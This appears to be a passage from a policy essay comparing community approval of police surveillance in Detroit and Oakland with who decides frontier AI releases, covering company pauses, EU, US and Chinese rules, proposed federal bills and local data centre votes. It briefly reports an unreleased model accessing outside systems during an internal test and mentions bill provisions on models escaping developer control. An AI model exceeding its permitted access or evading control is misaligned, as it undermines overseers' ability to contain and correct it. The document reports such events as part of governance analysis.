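The council was due to consider a renewal in June 2020, but the proposal was delayed for three months during an outcry over two wrongful identifications, Deadline Detroit's *Detroit facial recognition here to stay* reports. In September the council voted 6–3 for a two-year, $220,000 maintenance contract. WWJ's *Detroit council OKs contract for controversial facial recognition software* reports that 32 people spoke, most of them in opposition. One of the speakers, activist Tawana Petty, said the city was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. Council member James Tate explained his vote by saying that crime victims want "any and all tools that are possibly available".

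Even a vote against renewing the funding might not have stopped the Detroit police from using the surveillance software. Clare Garvie, a Georgetown University researcher who watched the meeting, said the police had hinted that they would keep using it without updates, according to Input's *Detroit votes to re-up funding for inaccurate surveillance software*.

Pandey and Saxena borrow a distinction from the philosopher Kelly Oliver between testimony, which an institution can log as a preference or concern, and witnessing, which describes a harm built into the institution itself. They think Petty was witnessing, and that the council mistook her words for a preference it could outweigh. But their evidence for the meeting is a short news report, WDET's *Detroit City Council Approves Facial Recognition Contract Extension Despite Opposition*, not the minutes or a recording, so readers can't tell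 from it what else the council discussed. The report does quote Petty making her point, and it names three members who voted no.

In 2021 the council unanimously passed an approval law, the Community Input Over Government Surveillance ordinance. Petty had supported the idea early on but withdrew her support, objecting to the undefined emergency exception and other concessions to the police. In BridgeDetroit's *Detroiters get oversight of surveillance technology but is it enough*, she described herself as "beyond exhausted". Pandey and Saxena take this as evidence that people who keep speaking and get no real answer become less able to act politically, which they treat as a separate harm. That is plausible, but we can't tell from one remark whether being ignored exhausted her or whether years of campaigning would have exhausted anyone.

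The new law requires the council to consider the kind of harm Petty had described, by finding that a technology will not have a disparate impact on any group before approving its purchase. But the police write the report the council relies on. Ramis Wadood, a lawyer at the ACLU of Michigan, told BridgeDetroit in 2023 that it was misleading for the police to declare that plate readers and gunshot sensors would not intrude on residents' rights.

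### Why did Oakland do better?

Pandey and Saxena think Oakland's law gave the public some control, rather than only lending decisions legitimacy, because it met four conditions. The council could refuse police requests, a commission outside the police reviewed them, the police had to justify them, and the duty to report continued every year. That control was limited because the police could still withhold documents, and the commission's nine volunteers had no full-time staff to pursue those documents.

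The comparison is mostly between Detroit before its approval law and Oakland after its own. Detroit's 2021 law met three of the four conditions on paper, since it required a council vote, a justification from the police and annual reports, but it lacked a commission like Oakland's. Two years later, BridgeDetroit could not find any annual surveillance reports online, and the city was treating tools it had owned before 2021 as exempt. An independent commission may therefore matter more than the other conditions, or Detroit may simply have enforced its law badly, and two cities are too few to tell which.

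### Could anything refute the argument?

Documents can show that officials recorded an objection badly, but not what officials would have done if nobody had objected. Detroit's official papers give "technical refinements" as the reason for withdrawing the first policy. If the real reason was public anger, a study of those papers would underestimate the effect of participation.

The three cases also can't show how common the trap is. Pandey and Saxena chose them because they differed in useful ways, which is a reasonable way to learn how something happens. But they could have found the same three cases in a country where nine in ten consultations change nothing or in one where half change nothing.

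Pandey and Saxena say they would be proved wrong if, in even one case, a well-designed participatory process without outside legal authority gave a community real accountability over an AI system that a public agency had deployed. This is a fair test of whether good facilitation is enough. It doesn't test their broader claim that institutions filter out demands not to deploy, because they would count any success under an approval law as a partial escape from that filtering, not as evidence against the claim.

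San Diego's 2026 vote to end its plate readers would not meet Pandey and Saxena's test, since the city had an approval law. But it counts against the broader claim, because the privacy board had recorded a demand to stop in an official memo and the council eventually acted on such a demand. Pandey and Saxena could reply that the council first ignored the memo and changed course only under political pressure from outside the hearings. That is largely true, but it suggests that institutions can record a demand to stop and still reject it until enough people with power support it.

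By September 2026, candidates of both parties around the country were attacking Flock's cameras in their campaigns, according to PBS News' *Flock cameras become midterm campaign target* (2026). Campaigns give people another way to demand that a city stop using them, one that doesn't depend on an agency's reporting categories.

A weaker version of the argument still holds, which is that institutions accept cheap changes that fit their plans more readily than demands to stop. The Spanish study of municipal proposals also found this. To test whether record-keeping is the cause, researchers could compare recordings of a large sample of hearings with the official summaries. If the summaries left out demands to stop much more often than requests for changes, that would support Pandey and Saxena's explanation. If the summaries included both equally well and councils still rejected the demands to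 stop, the cause would be the councils' power to refuse rather than the record-keeping.

### Facts and the right to sue

Southerland accepts that a formal process can make surveillance look more legitimate, but he would still use approval laws because the disclosures can help opponents organise and each required vote gives them an occasion to do so. He and the abolitionists therefore disagree partly about whether opponents gain more from the information than the police gain from official approval.

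Detroit residents went to court to enforce a law that requires the police to post a report online at least 14 days before any hearing on a purchase. In 2022 the police asked to extend and expand ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection system, but posted the report the day after the council had approved the extension. In October 2025, a majority of the appeal court held in *Eagan v City of Detroit* (Swartzle, 2025) that the city had repeatedly broken the rule. The court found that residents of the monitored precinct could sue because the sensors covered them and not the whole city. It also rejected the city's claim that ShotSpotter was exempt because the police already had it.

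The residents could not have brought this case without the law, and the ruling narrowed an exemption that had let older tools avoid scrutiny. But the court said it was "not at all clear" that there was any remedy, and left that question to the trial court. The city's lawyer said the ruling did not void the use of ShotSpotter, BridgeDetroit reported. Although opponents had won the legal argument on disclosure, the council narrowly extended the contract for nine months in June 2026, and the sensors stayed in place (Osborne and Herak, 2026, *Detroit City Council renews ShotSpotter after emotional testimony, heated council debate*).

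### Whose wishes should a council follow?

Councils also represent people who want surveillance. Tate could reasonably say that he had listened to Petty but given more weight to victims of crime. A council that always sided with the objectors at a hearing would be letting the people who attended make its decisions.

This is a good reply if the objectors are expressing a preference. It is weaker if they claim that the technology violates their rights, because rights are meant to protect people even when a majority would benefit from ignoring them. A wrongful arrest is still unfair to the person arrested, even if the software helped solve other cases. The council could still disagree that face recognition violates anyone's rights, but it should then explain why, and citing the wishes of crime victims wouldn't do that.

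The people who attend hearings may also be unrepresentative. Rodd Monts of the ACLU of Michigan said few, if any, of the residents at a packed 2019 board meeting on face recognition had come to ask for more surveillance. Yet in BridgeDetroit's *Detroit residents feel watched*, he said his organisation had at first stayed out of the dispute over police-monitored cameras because so many Detroiters felt unsafe and wanted them. His account of that support is fairly convincing because he opposes mass surveillance himself.

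Ha, Fan and Ostfeld surveyed a representative sample of 2,158 Detroit residents in 2025 for *Detroiters' Cautious and Conditional Support for Artificial Intelligence in Local Government* (2026). They found that 39% opposed the city using AI to identify crime suspects. WDIV's *Detroit survey finds limited support for AI in government beyond missing-child identification* (2026) reports that 34% supported it, so about 27% were neutral or unsure. Support rose to 57% for using AI to find missing children.

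The city was thus much more divided than the speakers at the 2020 hearing. But the survey doesn't show that the council followed the majority either, since more residents opposed the technology than supported it. The survey also took place five years after the vote, so opinion may have changed by then.

National opinion has turned against police licence plate readers. In a 2026 YouGov survey of 20,000 people, 46% opposed Flock's cameras in their communities and 38% favoured them, whereas a majority had favoured them the year before, according to Slashdot's *As Backlash Grows, More Americans Now Oppose Automated Police License Plate Readers*. The National Policing Institute's *The public has an opinion on ALPR cameras* reports that 54.4% of 1,435 adults were opposed and 34.6% were in favour. Yet nearly 60% of the same sample would keep existing programmes, according to Police1's *Survey*.

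At least one respondent in seven must therefore have opposed the cameras but wanted to keep the ones already installed. A council could cite the same survey either to refuse a new system or to renew an old one.

Surveys can correct for who attends a hearing, but not for people's misunderstandings of the proposal. When Detroit's police asked for a $5 million expansion of licence plate readers in 2023, virtually every resident who spoke in favour thought the cameras would reduce speeding, BridgeDetroit reported. The police had explained in their report that officers could not use them for traffic enforcement. A survey would also have counted those residents as supporters.

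## Who decides today whether a frontier AI model is released?

In the United States and Europe, the company that built a frontier AI model decides whether to release it, and the law mostly requires it to publish or report certain facts. No elected body there votes on the release, whereas Detroit's council had a vote on face recognition. China requires permission for public AI services, but officials grant it without asking the public.

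### From training to public release

The developer can stop a model at any step, starting with training. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, and the company itself decided when to stop and when to resume. In August it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during an internal test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). From 20 September to 1 October it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI has since cut frontier training off from the live internet, and it can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

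OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use by staff, and another before release. It has also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe enough. A safety case serves much the same purpose as the impact report under a surveillance approval law, and it has the same weakness, since the party that wants to go ahead presumably writes it. But a council has to vote after reading an impact report, whereas OpenAI set up its own review and can change it.

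OpenAI's managers do not have complete control over releases. When the company restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general insisted that a safety committee of its nonprofit parent have the power to halt a release, and OpenAI agreed. But the committee's members are unelected directors of the nonprofit, and there seems to be no public record of them using this power.

A developer can give a model to selected customers before releasing it publicly. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, reported that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave it to a small group of partners, such as Amazon Web Services, so they could repair their software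 before others had similar tools. It also published a 244-page model card describing the model's capabilities. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had never before published one for a model it was not selling.

Some people suspected that the announcement was a marketing exercise. InfoQ (2026) mentions a Reddit discussion that compared it with OpenAI's decision years earlier to withhold GPT-2. Willison, however, thought the restriction was necessary. Even if it also helped Anthropic's reputation, it was a real limit on deployment, because the company gave up sales to everyone outside the group.

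But Anthropic set this limit itself. No law required the company to hold the model back, and it didn't need outside approval to change course. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Two months may have been enough time for the partners to fix the worst flaws, but the public had no say in deciding that.

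### What the law requires in Europe

The European Union's AI Act has the most demanding rules of any Western law now in force. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if the developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

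A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties. Companies that sign it send the Commission's AI Office a report on each such model, normally by the time they release it, but they do not have to wait for an answer before release.

The Commission can stop a model, but this power works more like a later revocation than a veto. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act, its enforcement powers over these models began only in August 2026. A recall would not remove copies of the weights that people had already downloaded.

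### What the law requires in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model before or when they release it. They must also report serious incidents to the state's emergency office and regularly send it summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but the law doesn't let any state official refuse a release.

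Under California's law, a developer could publish its report at the same time as it releases the model, so residents would learn about the risks only after the company had decided to release it. The ACLU's model bill, by contrast, gives residents at least 21 days to read a police department's documents before the hearing.

New York came closer to forbidding dangerous releases. The version of its RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Even under the original version, the developer would have judged the risk first, and the attorney general could have sued afterwards.

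The European and Californian rules mainly require companies to explain their practices, so a company can address both with one document. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices fit both sets of rules. The document also describes a separate Preparedness Framework, which may go further than the law requires. OpenAI can tighten or loosen any requirements beyond the law as it likes.

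No federal statute requires a developer to get approval before release. In June 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), that set up a voluntary review. Developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, and the government can help choose those partners. If Anthropic had followed this procedure with Mythos Preview, officials would have had access to the model before Amazon did.

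The order covers only models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which ones qualify. So a model that was mediocre at hacking but very helpful to someone making a biological weapon might not qualify. This part of the order also cannot be used to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

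Google, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed in May to pre-release testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to techyes' *Trump ai executive order*. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported in July that the industry still did not know whether the review was truly voluntary. A company that wants federal contracts might find it hard to refuse, whatever the order provides.

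The public can't easily check how this works in practice. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration finalised the framework in August but did not publish it. In San Francisco, residents could at least read the rules that the police were breaking, even though the documents the police published were late and incomplete.

In September, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House statement promising independent audits and strong internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes this as a continuation of self-regulation. A moral commitment may influence a company that cares about its reputation, but it gives nobody the right to stop a release.

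### China's approval system

China requires companies to get permission before they offer certain AI services to the public. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, runs the system.

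A company first tests its own model. Under a technical standard from 2024, it must ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a set that it should answer. The 5% limit stops a company from passing by making its model refuse everything. The regulator's provincial office then reviews the application and sends it to the national office. An app that uses an already registered model can go through a quicker local procedure.

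By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed China's national procedure, 238 of them that year. A year later, Chinese officials put the total at more than 700. Even allowing for many small or specialised services, this is far more than the number of frontier models any Western regulator would have to review.

The regulator publishes the services that pass but not the ones that fail, so there is no comparable count of refusals. As with American police requests, the approvals alone don't show how many applicants changed their plans to get through. Scattered evidence suggests that some did. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that an AI company in Hangzhou had failed its first review without a clear reason. The company adjusted its model and passed on the second attempt, and the process took months.

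Baidu announced its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but did not open it to everyone until 31 August, when the first approvals came through. The delay was partly because the rules were not yet in force when Baidu announced the product. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that the regulator was holding up Apple and Alibaba's plan to offer Apple's AI features in China because of the trade dispute with the United States. If that is right, officials used a safety procedure to gain leverage in the dispute. Any government that can refuse approval could be tempted to do the same.

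The system clearly constrains companies, but much of the constraint is censorship. The first risk on the official list is content that violates "core socialist values". Residents have no hearing, no elected council votes on approval, and the regulator doesn't publish its reasons for refusing. The public learns only which services passed, which would barely reach the "informing" rung of Arnstein's ladder.

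China's procedure also has a gap that Western proposals share. The measures exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory can therefore train a very capable model and use it internally without registering it. This may partly explain how Chinese companies have built some of the world's best open-weight models despite the approval system, so their success is weak evidence of what a stricter licence would do.

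### Who could block a model under the American proposals?

The main bill before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte, Democrat Lori Trahan and four colleagues from both parties introduced in July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Anthropic privately circulated a competing draft, which Politico published in October. A third proposal, which the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed in June, would require CAISI to evaluate every frontier model before release.

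| Proposal | Who could block a model | What they would have to show | Outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | The government licenses them |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | An imminent risk of comparable size, from listed causes | They register with the government but need no licence |
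| Mandatory CAISI evaluation | Nobody, through the evaluation itself | Not applicable | CAISI tests the model |

The third proposal would make testing compulsory, but CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models. A staff shortage at CAISI would therefore favour the developer, much as one in San Francisco let police keep using their old tools.

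The other two proposals set almost the same threshold of harm, which is the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires the harm to come from a single incident, such as a model helping someone make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. In Anthropic's draft, the listed causes are biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

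They differ mainly on who decides. Suppose the Commerce Department learns on a Monday that a model due out on Friday gives detailed help with making a dangerous virus. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue a provisional order that same day to suspend the release. Normally the developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary could skip this step by explaining in writing why there was no time.

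The provisional order would last at most 45 days, and the Secretary could extend it only by making a written finding that explained the facts and reasons. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding. Orders could cover training and internal use as well as release, and would normally apply to later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs. These powers would be much broader than any in force in the United States or China, where the rules on release leave internal use largely to the developer.

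Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to persuade a judge before Friday. Courts can act that quickly in an emergency, but the department would have a harder case to make. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the court would not defer to the department or the outside evaluators. It would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from releasing the model.

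The word "imminent" could also matter. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", but the disaster itself can be further off. A model that made it much easier to build a weapon could pose such a risk on the day of release, even if an attack was probably a year away. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge who read "imminent" in its everyday sense might want evidence that an attack was near, which would rarely exist before release.

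Anthropic has a reasonable argument for involving a court. The president can fire the Secretary of Commerce, and could use the emergency power against a company that had annoyed him. Hashim thinks the draft reflects Anthropic's experience with "a capricious executive branch", although he finds the draft far too weak. The FRONTIER Act provides some protection against abuse by requiring the Secretary to notify Congress within three days and publish final orders, and by letting courts set orders aside. But a company might lose several weeks of sales before it won its case.

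Anthropic described the draft to Politico as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that, after the criticism, the company conceded that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. The revision may change some of these terms. Hashim also considers the draft's rules on company security and on AI systems that do AI research better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

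### How much would outside evaluators decide?

Both bills rely on private evaluators to notice a dangerous model. In each, an evaluator that found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the government. Under Anthropic's draft, the developer may pay the evaluator as long as the fee does not depend on the result. The evaluator still has a conflict of interest, because a strict evaluator may not get hired again. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the group LawAI, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

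The FRONTIER Act is meant to prevent this by licensing evaluators. An evaluator would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, and could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe. It would have to report at least every six months on the largest developers, which are companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Smaller frontier developers would face lighter duties, although a small company could also build a dangerous model.

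The FRONTIER Act's evaluators would ask whether an AI model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The ACLU's model bill sets a similar test for councils, but a council can count any harm, including loss of privacy, while the evaluators would count only catastrophic risk. Council members also have to answer to voters. An unfavourable report from the evaluators would not by itself stop a release.

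Neither bill would therefore give the public or its representatives the power to approve models. A developer could release a model unless someone showed that it was extremely dangerous, whereas under an approval law the police must wait until the council approves. Neither bill would let people refuse a model that replaced teachers or imitated dead relatives just because most of them didn't want it.

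Passing either bill also looks difficult. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act as pending before a House committee in September. None of the 11 AI bills that committees cleared over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 expire and have to be reintroduced. The new Democratic majority may be keener to regulate AI, so reintroduced versions could be stricter.

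### A lawsuit to stop development

Four nonprofit groups have asked a judge to stop major AI companies from developing or deploying new AI models, which Congress has not done. They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco on 12 November 2026, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). The groups, which include the consumer organisation Public Citizen, cite cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings that AI could destroy humanity.

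The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint lists five allegedly unlawful practices, including developing superintelligence and self-improving AI systems. By the next day, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

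The groups have a difficult case. Since a 2004 ballot measure, private plaintiffs under this law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice. California's highest court has accepted that money an organisation spends to counter a practice can count as a loss, so the groups may meet this test. They must then persuade a judge that training a model is unlawful or unfair even though the state's AI law allows it if the developer publishes the required documents. A judge may also be reluctant to halt a whole industry and may prefer to leave that decision to the legislature.

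The suit could have an effect even if the plaintiffs don't win. If the case gets far enough, the companies may have to hand over internal documents about risks, just as earlier lawsuits have revealed how police used surveillance tools. The companies might also agree to a settlement with terms such as a fixed waiting period before each release.

Anthropic's draft bill could close this route. Hashim reports that it would stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Congress could end the case by changing the law, much as San Francisco's supervisors made the Union Square protesters' appeal moot. California's AI law and the lawsuit would both be much weaker, and the public would depend almost entirely on federal officials to ask for a halt.

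### The Paris Call

International agreements do not give anyone a veto over releases either. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outsiders test models "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk.

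The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Shared alerts could still be useful, because a government that learns of an incident at one company can ask the others whether their models do the same thing. But a signatory can release a model without outside testing, and not break its promise, if it considers such testing inappropriate for that model.

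## Where has the public been asked about AI, and what sign-off has been proposed?

AI companies have asked members of the public how their models should behave, but not whether to release them. People have had much more power over data centres, which house the computers used to train and run AI. In 2026, American voters and local councils blocked many data centres.

### What the developers asked

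OpenAI started in 2023 by paying others to design ways of consulting the public, but it did not promise to follow any of the results. Applicants for a grant under OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) chose at least one policy question from the company's list and proposed a process for answering it. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), nearly 1,000 applications came from 113 countries, and a committee of employees and outside experts gave ten teams $100,000 each.

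One team worked with American participants to draw up rules for chatbots. Every rule, including those on vaccine information, had the support of more than 72% of Democrats, 72% of independents and 72% of Republicans. Ordinary people can therefore agree on fairly specific rules, even on a subject that divides the parties. But each session also included a few people who thought it was always wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions, and they strongly disliked the result of the majority vote.

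Many of the teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from day to day. Some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, so an online panel might approve a model that the wider public would refuse. After the grants, OpenAI formed a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its models.

In 2023, Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans voted online on statements about how a chatbot should behave, and they could add their own. They cast more than 38,000 votes on 1,127 statements. Anthropic turned the statements with broad support into a constitution, its term for a list of principles used in training. It then trained one small model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The two did about equally well on tests of knowledge and maths,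 and the model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias.

This design let Anthropic directly compare results with and without the public's input, which studies of approval laws have not been able to do. But it showed only how public input changes a model, not how it changes a company's decisions. Anthropic did not sell the public's model, but in 2024 it added a disability rights principle from the exercise to the constitution of its commercial model, Claude 3. Anthropic chose which of the participants' principles to use.

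Meta held a "community forum" on chatbots in October 2023 with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The 1,545 participants came from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. They answered a questionnaire before and after discussing the subject in small groups and putting questions to experts. Most accepted human-like chatbots as long as users knew they were talking to an AI. Meta treated the answers as advice. The Stanford lab has since run a forum on AI agents for a group of companies that includes Meta.

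### OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec

OpenAI's largest exercise of this kind concerned its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), the company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained the rankings, without reading the Model Spec itself.

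OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking, one of its own models, rank the same answers using the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. If OpenAI counted agreement over pairs of answers, random rankings would have scored about 50%, so 80% is good but less impressive than it sounds. OpenAI also noted that the model had already been trained on human preferences, which probably influenced how it read the document. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Model Spec.

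The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and AI models turned them into proposed changes. OpenAI reviewed these internally, adopted some, postponed others, and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or practicality. It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant.

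OpenAI had a fair reason to make the final decisions itself. Participants judged one conversation at a time, so they had little occasion to consider the effects of millions of people using the same feature, for example to produce targeted political persuasion. But the company also said it was less likely to adopt changes that ranked higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy of instructions, which left the public with the least influence over the rules that matter most.

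OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes mechanisms like this one as a way "to help keep humanity in control" of AI. That overstates what participants could do, since the exercise counts only as consultation on Arnstein's ladder of participation. It also had no bearing on any release. OpenAI had released GPT-5 about three weeks before publishing the results.

### Citizens' assemblies

Governments have also convened citizens to discuss AI, but gave them no more power. In early 2024 Belgium, which then held the presidency of the Council of the European Union, brought together 60 residents to write recommendations on European AI policy. Negotiators had already agreed on the main terms of the EU's AI Act in December 2023, so the panel, much like the French debate on nanotechnology, came too late to affect them. No government or company seems to have given any citizens' assembly, including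 those held in 2025 and 2026, the power to stop a model.

### Local votes on data centres

Data centres need land, and in most of the United States local governments decide what people may build on it. A council can refuse to rezone a field, and in many places residents can collect signatures to put the question on the ballot. Opponents of data centres could therefore use an existing veto.

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 data center projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of the year, roughly as much as in all of 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of active opposition groups grew from 396 to 833 over the same period. In the second quarter, opponents blocked or delayed 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

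*Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports only 16 projects, worth $64 billion, for the third quarter. This figure comes from a different tracker, Relae, which counted cancellations but not delays, so the lower number does not mean that opposition faded. By the same measure, cancellations more than doubled from seven in the third quarter of 2025.

Local governments formally denied seven of the 16 projects and stopped four more with zoning bans. Developers withdrew the other five. Withdrawals are easier to count here than in police surveillance, because a developer usually has to announce a site or apply for a permit. But the trackers will still miss a company that looked at a town, saw the opposition and never applied.

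These figures probably overstate how much building the opposition prevented. A developer may blame residents for a project that lacked money or electricity, and a developer turned down in one county can apply in the next. Most delayed projects may eventually go ahead. Still, seven formal denials in one quarter are a lot compared with the very few on record under approval laws for police technology.

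One likely reason is that police are part of the city government and can tell the council that they need a tool to solve crimes, while a data centre developer is usually an outside company whose product people can use wherever it builds. The neighbours live with drawbacks such as noise and demand for water and power. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, notes that data centres can also bring jobs and tax revenue, but voters in 2026 rarely found these persuasive.

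### What was on the ballot

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres. They chose to limit data centres in 40 of them, according to *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026), a lobbying firm's tally of early, unofficial results. The exception appears to have been Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Six other communities had voted earlier in the year, all against data centres, and three more votes were due in December.

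In a September count of 38 measures, residents had put 31 on the ballot through petitions, and local governments had referred the other seven. Some of the votes could not stop anything.

| Type of measure | Number in 2026 | Effect when voters choose to limit data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Ban or moratorium | 24 | No new permits, permanently or for a period such as 180 days |
| Advisory question | 10 | None in law |
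| Vote on a specific project | 9 | Usually blocks the rezoning, public finance or agreement that the project needs |
| Approval or zoning rule | 7 | Later projects face new conditions, in some places including a public vote |

At least five of the seven measures in Illinois were advisory, so officials there can still approve a data centre. The nine votes on specific projects are the best evidence of constraint, because someone needed the voters' consent to build on a named site.

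The effect of bans is harder to judge, since a town can ban something nobody has proposed to build there. Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*, reports that governments are increasingly adopting restrictions before a project arrives. Some of these bans may change nothing, while others may keep developers away without anyone recording a refusal.

Many of the bans apply only to data centres that need more than 25 megawatts of power, much as the EU's AI Act picks out models by the amount of computing used to train them. Both thresholds are easy to check, but a developer could stay below the power limit by splitting a project into several smaller sites, unless the rule counts them together.

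Voters in one Wisconsin community passed a rule that any development there costing more than $450 million needs their consent. This is the closest thing to a standing duty to get public approval. Campaigners in Massachusetts want to go further with a statewide initiative that would require two-thirds of local voters to approve a data centre before it could get a permit. If the initiative qualifies, it will be on the ballot in November 2028.

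Voters can decide well only if they know what a company wants to build. *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium* (Jackson and Bernard, 2026) mentions advice from Cuyahoga County, Ohio, on how to spot data centre applications that use vague labels such as "light industrial". Some developers also have officials sign non-disclosure agreements, which several state bills would prohibit or limit. By contrast, the police who gave city councils incomplete descriptions of their software had a legal duty to describe it.

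### Can states override local voters?

West Virginia has the clearest law against local vetoes. Under *§5B-2-21b* of the West Virginia Code, data centres that the state certifies as "high impact" do not need to follow county or city rules on zoning, noise, lighting or land use. *High Impact Data Center Program* (State of West Virginia, 2025) confirms that they are also exempt from local building permits and inspections. A town there could hold a vote on such a data centre, but the result would have no legal effect. In January 2026 a state senator introduced *Senate Bill 658* (Garcia, 2026) to restore local control.

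Few states currently seem likely to copy West Virginia. Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) argues that states have joined the local crackdown instead of stopping it, although many of them have overridden local limits on new housing. In July 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered the first statewide moratorium, which pauses permits for up to a year for data centres of 50 megawatts or more. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium in the spring, but the governor vetoed it.

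*Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August, in most states, at least one city or county had moved to pause data center construction. In California alone, local governments passed or proposed at least 26 resolutions, moratoriums or bans between June and October, according to LAist's *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (2026).

State law changed more slowly. Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, counted 473 state and federal bills in the 2026 legislatures. By the end of July, 47 of them had become law or passed as resolutions. Only 16 of those 47 imposed new rules on data centres, and nine cut existing incentives. Bernard thinks studies, modest rules and smaller tax breaks may do little to slow construction.

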